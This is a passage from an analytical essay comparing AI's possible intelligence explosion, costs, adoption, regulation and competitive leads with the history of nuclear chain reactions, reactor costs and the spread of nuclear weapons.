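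With *c* at 0.39, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This dramatic result rests on very uncertain inputs. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make *r* look too high. *r* could also look too low, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. Ho and Whitfill themselves think both the data and the models in this work are flawed, so they call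 for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents launched, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, roughly 60% of what is needed, though the effect seems to be growing.

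The 9% is a rough figure based on reports of how much faster AI makes engineers. People can be badly wrong about this, like the programmers in the 2025 trial who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The 9% is still a more direct measurement than the historical estimates of *r*, because it comes from AI helping with research, while those estimates come from adding human researchers.

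Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it for long. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, though the paper's own forecast is higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the algorithms used in a model's main training have become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, ordinary progress would bring a tenfold improvement in about two years, so an explosion that stopped there would be disruptive but limited.

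### Not enough chips, not enough time

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once models reach that level. But those models would have to share the developer's chips to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments.

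An intelligence explosion based on software alone is possible only if extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this with two economic models and got opposite answers. In the basic model, researchers can replace compute well enough. TheOTHER model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and there researchers can't replace the missing compute. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which model is closer to the truth. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at full size, but some methods only show their value in very large systems.

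Progress can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces it to 50.5, and no further improvement to that step can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then slows when the other step becomes the obstacle.

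Time is a separate limit, and here the nuclear comparison is more helpful. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from chain reactions, epidemics and population growth for the time AI takes to go once round the loop. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years. The AI then runs twice as fast and needs one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years.

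If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so growth stays finite. It can still be extremely fast. If the minimum in Solomonoff's example were three months, computers would eventually double in speed four times a year, a sixteenfold gain. Ord expects such a minimum to exist, but he warns that progress at ten times the human pace would be dangerous even if it never accelerated further.

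Long training runs may therefore slow AI progress somewhat as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction. A run can take three months or more, which gives people time to test the previous model and decide whether to continue. But the timing of delayed neutrons is a fixed physical property, whereas AI developers are trying to train models faster and can also improve a finished model in smaller, quicker steps. If those steps were enough to keep progress accelerating, long training runs would no longer hold it back, much as delayed neutrons no longer restrain a reactor past prompt criticality.

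Other parts of the loop are slower still. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and production has the longest because it requires new factories. If better software can't sustain an explosion by itself, adding better chips might, but the explosion would be slower and outsiders would have more time to notice it.

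According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a podcast interview from July 2026, Ord thinks AI that improves itself will probably not start an intelligence explosion, but he considers one credible. That view seems reasonable as long as changing one assumption about experiments can reverse the answer.

### What the companies reported in 2026

AI now does a large share of the work in AI companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. By the same figures, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

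These shares measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project, and AI cuts that to zero. The project then takes 75% as long, so the team works only a third faster even though AI writes all the code. The rest of the time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for results and deciding what they mean.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

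This is a general judgment about his own company's products, and it does not show whether progress has sped up. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress, because progress might otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. The article also links AI's help to the company's faster launch schedule, but a company can release models more often while improving each one by less.

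AI has also begun to do well at parts of research other than writing code. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI, working alone, found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. In some situations, AI predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

AI with better judgment could partly get round the limit on compute that Whitfill and Wu describe, because a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment needs half the compute to make the same progress. But Chan and colleagues point out that success on tests does not always make real work faster, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If better judgment does speed up research as a whole, progress on measures like the Epoch Capabilities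 Index should get faster.

### Two kinds of sudden change

People who compare AI with a chain reaction sometimes also mention how suddenly nuclear weapons arrived. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that the chain reaction and the sudden arrival are separate facts. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best one was about 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

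The historical jump from TNT to the atomic bomb is different from the sudden change in a single pile, which does very little until it reaches critical mass and then reacts very quickly. Yudkowsky uses the pile as his comparison, suggesting that a developer could keep improving an AI system with little effect until it reached the level where it began to improve itself. His comparison doesn't address whether AI as a technology will make a jump like the one in explosives.

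Grace considered whether critical mass might also explain the historical jump, since it rules out very small, weak nuclear bombs. She found that it could explain only a tiny part. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if explosives had become steadily more powerful in that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and nothing in nature falls in between. Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI.

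In other technologies, either kind of suddenness can occur without the other. A barrel of gunpowder explodes all at once, but gunpowder improved slowly over centuries. The electric telegraph raised the speed of messages from that of a horse or train to nearly that of light, but it has no critical size at which it suddenly begins to work.

A self-improving AI system could therefore take off without a jump like that of 1945. AI has passed through many intermediate levels, and the software tasks that models can complete have grown from those that take people seconds to those that take hours. If the loop crossed its threshold, models would probably still pass through each higher level, but more quickly. Developers and governments would still see each level before the next, but they would have less time to test the models and respond. A jump could also happen without self-improvement, if human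 researchers found a method as far ahead of current ones as fission was ahead of TNT. Fission shows that such a method can exist in one field, but that is no reason to think one exists in AI.

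## Will AI's costs and adoption stall as nuclear power's did?

Even if AI keeps improving, it will change the economy only as fast as companies can afford to build it and people find uses for it. Nuclear power ran into trouble because reactors got more expensive and demand for electricity grew less than planners had expected. American buyers ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, and they eventually cancelled almost half of all the reactors they had ordered.

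### Costs that fall with practice, and costs that rise

Making something many times usually makes it cheaper, because workers get faster and managers stop repeating mistakes. Economists describe this with the equation

*C* = *C*₀ × *X*⁻ᵇ

where *C*₀ is the cost of the first unit, *X* is the total output so far and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. Each time *X* doubles, the cost changes by a factor of 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate is the resulting percentage fall, 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

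In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used their data to calculate learning rates, with *X* as the gigawatts of capacity that the world had started to build. American reactors had a learning rate of 23% until the total reached about 32 gigawatts, and −94% after that. The values of *b* are 0.38 and −0.96. With a starting cost of 100, three doublings at each rate look like this:

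| Doublings of output | Cost at a rate of 23% | Cost at a rate of −94% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 77 | 194 |
| 2 | 59 | 376 |
| 3 | 46 | 730 |

If a reactor cost 100 at the start, three doublings at the first rate would cut its cost to 46, and three more at the second would raise it to about 333.

Lang found similar reversals in Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and India, though they came later and most were milder. He calculates that if the early rates had continued, nuclear power might now cost about a tenth of what it does.

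That is hard to believe, because the early rates rest on unusual plants. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler responded to Lovering and her colleagues in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They point out that the first American reactors were demonstration plants, many with an output of only tens of megawatts. The next group were the turnkey plants, which the manufacturers sold at a loss. Part of the early fall in cost therefore came from building larger reactors and selling them below cost. The later rise is better established, because it appears in every study of American reactors.

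### Did reactors have to become more expensive?

Reactor construction costs rose in France, even though conditions there seemed the most favorable for lowering them. One state-owned company ordered the reactors in long series of the same design, and the safety rules were fairly stable. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, found that the cost per kilowatt, after inflation, rose by a factor of about 3.5 between the first reactors and the last four. He had no costs for individual reactors, so he divided each year's total construction spending among the reactors then being built. Different assumptions about the timing of the spending gave factors between 3 and 4.2.

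In 2012 the French government's auditors published construction costs for all 58 of the country's reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used these figures and found that costs rose by a factor of only about 1.5. They also found that costs fell as France built more reactors of the same type. Larger reactors cost more per unit of power, although France had chosen them to save money.

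Koomey and his co-authors, who include Grubler, object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and reported reactors only in pairs. The omitted costs would add 14% to the total of €73 billion, but if they were spread evenly over all the reactors, the last would still cost 1.5 times as much as the first. Grubler's figure could be right only if much of the omitted money went on the last few reactors. Both sides agree that French reactor costs rose, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

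Lovering and her co-authors concluded from data on seven countries that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea is the only country in the data where costs have fallen since the 1970s, and that its figures come from the national nuclear company and nobody has independently audited them. If the Korean figures are right, rising costs are not inevitable but are still usual, and the usual outcome matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for a reactor.

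South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and two begun in 1997 cost $1,690, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). The newest reactors in the data cost somewhat more. They also took longer to build, partly because of a scandal over certificates for reactor parts. South Korea imported a proven design, standardised it and had one company build it repeatedly.

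China is a second and larger exception, which makes the first harder to dismiss. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that Chinese construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. They attribute the drop mainly to domestic suppliers, since some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imported ones. Chinese companies also get cheap state loans and usually finish a reactor in five or six years. The researchers had to assemble the costs from public sources, and they warn that exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries unreliable.

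Nearly all these figures are overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Koomey and colleagues think leaving out interest hides much of the problem. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of 100, the builder spends the money evenly over the construction period, and interest is 8% a year. The total with interest is about 122 if construction takes five years and about 164 if it takes 12, for the same concrete, steel and labour. The high interest rates of the late 1970s and early 1980s made each year of delay even more expensive.

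### What went wrong on American building sites

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tested whether costs fell when American companies repeated a design. They looked at the four designs built most often. For three, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest.

The team then divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items and compared their costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Materials, labour and equipment for the plant itself accounted for the rest. Workers in a survey from the period were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or because another crew was in the way.

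Reactors are especially prone to such problems because most of the construction work happens on site. A solar panel factory can fix a fault in its process and improve the next million panels. A construction manager who learns something at one power station may not build another for years, and the next site will have different ground, workers and suppliers.

Changing rules made reactors harder to build. The number of official guides on reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count by the analyst Charles Komanoff that Pielke cites. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and redo it.

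It is hard to say how much of the cost this explains. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attribute about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interrupting construction. Safety also influenced redesigns, so regulation probably accounts for more than that. But the building makes up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, and regulation's share could be different for the rest of the plant.

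French experience suggests that builders' own choices can raise costs even when regulation adds little. Grubler blames the French increase mainly on larger reactors, the replacement of American parts with French ones, and an entirely new design at the end of the program. He thinks safety improvements had little effect, although Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety records had cost more. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) reports that the builders of Flamanville 3, the latest French reactor and another new design, expected to take 54 months and spend €3.2 billion, but took 17 years and spent more than €23 billion.

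### The orders stopped before the accident

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Many people date the end of American nuclear expansion to the accident.

The official record points to an earlier date:

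| Period | Reactors ordered in the United States | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1974 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975 to 1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979 to 1984 | 0 | 60 |
| 1985 to 2003 | 0 | 11 |

Companies had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, 43% of the 124 they eventually cancelled. In 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, they postponed about half of their nuclear projects. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report from that time that attributed the postponements to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

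A modest drop in the growth of electricity demand can eliminate most of the need for new power stations. If demand grows by 7% a year, a country that uses 100 units of electricity needs 97 more after ten years. At 2.5% a year it needs only 28 more, and so 71% fewer new power stations. American power companies had ordered their reactors when demand was growing by about 7% a year, and the oil crisis of 1973 ended that rate of growth.

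France also overestimated demand. A government commission expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. The state-owned power company kept building anyway and ended up with too many reactors and a large debt. Lower demand stopped construction much sooner in the United States, where companies had to persuade lenders and state regulators to pay for new reactors.

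The Three Mile Island accident did make reactors more expensive and slower to build. Pielke reports that reactors under construction at the time and later completed cost 2.8 times as much as those finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build. These ratios probably exaggerate the accident's effect, because among reactors begun in the same year, projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979 and so to be counted in the later group. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years despite the accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

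By the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, no American company had ordered a reactor for eight years. The accident mattered more in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. After Fukushima in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors by 2022, while China adopted stronger safety features and kept building reactors. The response to an accident seems to depend heavily on how much a government wanted nuclear power beforehand and on what else could supply the electricity.

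### Cheaper answers and more expensive models

Rising cost is the easiest cause of nuclear power's stall to check for in AI. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. For the cheapest class of models, the price halves about every 1.1 years.

The price per token can be misleading because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves but a model uses four times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year among the models that offered the best value. Among all models, it fell about half as fast.

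They estimate that better algorithms cut prices roughly threefold each year. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest of the decline. Competition may not lower prices for much longer, since a company can give up its profit margin only once.

By the measure used for nuclear costs, AI has a high learning rate, though nobody can calculate it exactly because companies do not publish their total output. If, for illustration, that output grew tenfold a year, it would double about 3.3 times a year, and a fivefold annual fall in price would mean a learning rate of about 38%. But AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers, as the makers of turnkey reactors did. Open-weight models provide a partial check, because competition between the companies that run them keeps prices close to cost. Those prices have also fallen quickly.

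But the best models are getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If the best model one year costs $10 per task, a year later another model might do the task equally well for $1.50, while the new best model does it better for $50. Users can choose either one, whereas nobody in 1985 could buy a 1970 reactor for a seventh of its original price.

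Toby Ord thinks the best models will remain expensive to use. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord argues that this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which customers have to pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast and that Ord's estimates rest on little data. They could both be right if the newest abilities always start out expensive and become cheap within a year or two.

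Training costs are rising as well. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that pace, a run that costs $100 million would cost more than $600 billion ten years later, so the growth must eventually slow unless revenue keeps up. American companies paid more and more for reactors that produced roughly the same amount of electricity, whereas AI developers spend more because they choose to train larger and better models. If the money ran out, developers could still sell their existing models, which would probably keep getting cheaper to run.

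### Where AI does resemble a power station

Data centres share several of nuclear power's difficulties. Companies build them on site, need local permission, and spend the money before they have customers. Data centres also need a large supply of electricity. But much of their cost goes on chips and servers, which factories make in large numbers. Companies can also finish a data centre in a year or two, so they pay less interest during construction and can change their plans sooner.

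AI investors therefore have more reason to study the nuclear industry's mistake about demand than any other part of its history. An electricity company that prepared for ten years of growth at 7% and got 2.5% would have ended up with 35% of its capacity idle. AI companies are betting on much faster growth, which makes a wrong forecast more dangerous. If a company builds for demand that triples every year and demand only doubles, more than half of its capacity is idle after two years.

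AI companies have found paying customers so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at $19 billion in early 2026. OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 was about $16 billion. But only very rapid growth in sales could justify the roughly $650 billion that the four largest investors planned to spend in 2026. If sales grow too slowly, construction could stop as suddenly as reactor orders did in 1975. A finished data centre would still be useful, unlike a half-built reactor, and its owner would probably rent it out cheaply, but its chips would be out of date within a few years.

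### Is AI a normal technology?

A technology can be cheap and still take decades to change how people work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this about AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI's effects to be large but slow to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Methods can improve in months. Developers then have to make products reliable enough for a particular job, which they often learn to do only from experience with real users. Finally, organisations have to change their procedures, training and legal responsibilities. Faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up these later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One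 of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which performed well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Scott Alexander and other writers connected with the *AI 2027* scenario replied that professionals such as doctors were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. A second reply is that AI could do much of the adapting itself. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rearrange the floor, but an AI agent can use the software a company already has, and a capable one could reorganise the company's files and procedures. Customers can also move to new firms built around AI, although this is harder in hospitals and courts than in software.

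The figures for personal use favour the critics. The AI Index reports that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, reached 53% adoption among Americans aged 18 to 64 within three years of ChatGPT's release, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The same report includes a Microsoft estimate of only 28.3% for the United States, so the number depends a great deal on how researchers define a user. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons because a personal computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, and trying it once is not the same as depending on it.

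Data on AI use inside companies gives them more support. In a 2025 survey, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but fewer than 10% used AI agents widely in almost any business function. Even in information technology departments, about two thirds had no agents. Agents have improved a lot since then, so their use is probably higher now.

Another study in the AI Index asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up all generative AI for a month. By early 2026 the average among users was $125, but the median was only $11.40. A minority get a great deal out of AI, while the typical user could do without it fairly easily. But the median had been $3.40 a year earlier, so ordinary users are finding it more valuable.

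On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deep use lags behind first use, but a lag of several decades looks too long. Even if the lag is that long, their argument doesn't imply a stall like nuclear power's. Slow adoption means growth continues for a long time, whereas reactor orders stopped because buyers no longer wanted reactors at their price.

### Could regulation do to AI what it did to reactors?

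Some people who oppose strict AI laws say that over-regulation killed nuclear power and could kill AI as well. Regulation had already begun to raise costs when American reactor orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, so it probably contributed. But it was not the only cause, because demand and finances were also getting worse. The World Nuclear Association represents the industry and has reason to criticize regulators, yet its *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the long gap in construction largely to cheaper gas and frequent delays.

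Pielke's narrower argument fits the record better. He argues that the worst damage came from rules that changed after construction had started, and he wants the law to require evidence of a substantial hazard before regulators can demand such changes. South Korea and China also regulate reactors, but their builders usually knew what they had to build before they began.

A late rule change would normally cost an AI company less than it cost the builders of nuclear plants, who had to break up concrete to meet new requirements. An AI developer can often adjust a finished model with some further training or add a filter to its outputs. A rule that forced a company to repeat its main training run would be much more expensive.

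The strictest limits on AI companies' building plans in the United States now come from towns and counties. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts more than 300 bans and pauses on data centres since 2023, most of them from 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. State governments have been more hesitant. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that state bills were struggling to pass, but New York has since introduced the first statewide pause on very large data centres.

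Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports that opponents blocked or delayed the 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next three months. These totals include projects that will start late or move elsewhere, so they overstate how much capacity the industry has lost.

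Local bans hurt data centres less than they would hurt power stations, because a model can serve a town from a thousand miles away. Bans will still raise costs if companies have to settle for worse sites or wait longer for electricity. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, finds that governments increasingly set restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. These early restrictions cost developers much less than new rules halfway through construction, which the nuclear industry faced.

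### Could one accident stop AI?

American companies had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. People usually cite the accident as evidence that a single bad accident could stop AI, but it is better evidence that an accident can finish off an industry already in trouble. AI in 2026 has fast-growing sales and strong government support, so it is more like the Chinese nuclear industry at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011 than the American one in 1979.

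Driverless cars offer a small test, within AI, of whether an accident can stall a technology. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about what happened, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on driverless taxis. Waymo kept operating its own driverless taxis and expanded to more cities.

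A much larger AI disaster could affect the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes at every American reactor because they feared that others had the same weaknesses. Frontier models also have a lot in common, and thousands of products can depend on a single one. If an AI system helped to kill many people, governments might restrict all models of similar ability until someone could explain what had gone wrong. Developers often can't explain their models' behaviour, so this might take a long time. But nobody could recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

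Public opinion might support such restrictions. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Few Americans call technology the country's most important problem, which suggests that the worry is widespread but not yet very strong. It is stronger where people expect a data centre nearby. Stan reports that the number of groups opposing data centres doubled to 833, in 49 states. Many of these groups object to noise or to the use of land, water and electricity, and their members may use chatbots themselves. An accident could give them a reason to oppose AI as well as data centres.

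No major country had halted AI development by early December 2026. Even the Pentagon, after its dispute with Anthropic, only changed suppliers. The year's most notable stops were pauses OpenAI and Anthropic chose themselves. In the nuclear industry, too, most decisions to stop came from the companies paying, but they were worried about money, whereas Anthropic says it is worried about safety.

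## How long did a nuclear lead last, and what does that say about leads in AI?

A developer that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up, so the risk of pausing depends on how far ahead it is. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. In AI, the best models that anyone can download are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### From one nuclear power to five

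Ord lists when the first five nuclear powers developed three kinds of weapon. The numbers in brackets are years behind the United States.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

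A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, which can make it hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955, so the American lead was one year or three, depending on which test counts. The missile dates seem to be those of entry into service. The Soviet Union made the first successful flight in August 1957, and the United States followed in November 1958. China was the last of the five to test a fission bomb, but it had a hydrogen bomb three years later, before France did.

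The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly sooner than American officials had expected. Three weeks after the test, the CIA was still telling the government that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The United States was still ahead, though, with well over a hundred bombs.

### Proof, publication and spies

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed one of the most important secrets, that a bomb was possible. Until then, a government could spend a fortune on a serious programme and get nothing. For example, a government that valued a bomb at 10, expected a programme to cost 4 and put the chance of success at 30% would lose 1 on average, because 0.3 × 10 is only 3. Once another country's bomb had worked, it might put the chance at about 90%, and the same programme would gain 5 on average. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942,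 after spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima.

Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and guessed why, so even the silence gave them information. Ord dates this to 1940, though the physicist Georgy Flerov warned Stalin about the silence in 1942.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report. Groves had commissioned it because the project's scientists would soon go home and talk. A public account let him draw a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could be imprisoned for revealing.

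The report covered enrichment, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the report "brilliantly misleading" because it concentrated on physics and largely omitted the harder chemistry and engineering. Still, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, a group of physicists in Pennsylvania used it as a starting point, worked out further details in seminars and compiled them for publication in early 1946.

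The censors also mistakenly drew attention to reactor poisoning by cutting a sentence about it from the second version. In reactor poisoning, some products of fission absorb so many neutrons that they can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the cut and realised that the sentence mattered.

The Soviet Union learned little else from the report, because its spies had already supplied about 10,000 typed pages, by one Soviet estimate. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, so Moscow had it about as early as the American scientists did. Spies at Los Alamos later provided details of the implosion bomb.

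Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The two-year figure comes from Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on when the Soviet Union learned of the plutonium route. It learned of the route from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. If these estimates are right, the American monopoly would have lasted only five or six years without any spies, so spying cannot be the main reason the Soviet Union caught up.

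### Ore, factories and decisions

The United States and Britain tried to keep uranium from everyone else, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. At first the shortage badly hurt the Soviet programme, which had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, when a graphite reactor needed about 50. Soviet troops then found uranium in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, thought this brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Low-grade ore is common, and a government that wants a bomb badly enough will pay to process it, so controlling the best ore could only delay other countries' programmes.

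Knowing how to build a bomb was not enough without factories either. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain tested its bomb three years after the Soviet Union. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with allies, and the British government did not decide to build its own bomb until January 1947. France committed to building one later still. The gaps in the table include years when a country was hardly trying, so they overstate how long a determined rival needs.

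The task also got easier with time. Every wartime programme that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges gave up on them. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work with fairly minor changes, and Ord estimates they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A country that started later could skip the enormous plants that had taken up most of the Manhattan Project's budget.

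### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard tried to lengthen the lead over Germany by keeping results out of print. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret, which had almost no effect. In early 1939, when he realised that fission might make a chain reaction possible, he asked Fermi in New York and Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority.

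Leading American and British physicists agreed to hold back publication, but Joliot-Curie refused. According to Smyth, this was apparently because a letter had gone to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot-Curie's team published its neutron measurements in April, and the German war office started its project soon afterwards.

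A voluntary agreement of this kind fails if a single group leaves it. If each group has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is 59% with five groups and 12% with 20. Some physicists also opposed secrecy on principle. Niels Bohr thought science had to be open and stand above national disputes.

Szilard did better once the war had begun. He got Fermi to withhold his measurement of graphite, and in May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on what turned out to be the plutonium route to a bomb. Many accounts treat the graphite decision as his greatest success, because the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly ruled graphite out and Fermi's figure might have corrected him.

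Both successes look smaller on closer inspection. Soviet physicists published a good measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the Germans apparently never noticed. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) adds that Fermi and Bothe had both used a wrong value for carbon in their calculations, and that the Americans came close to rejecting graphite too. German scientists worked out the plutonium idea for themselves in July 1940, only two months after the Americans. The silence instead held back the Soviet Union, which did not find out about it until 1943.

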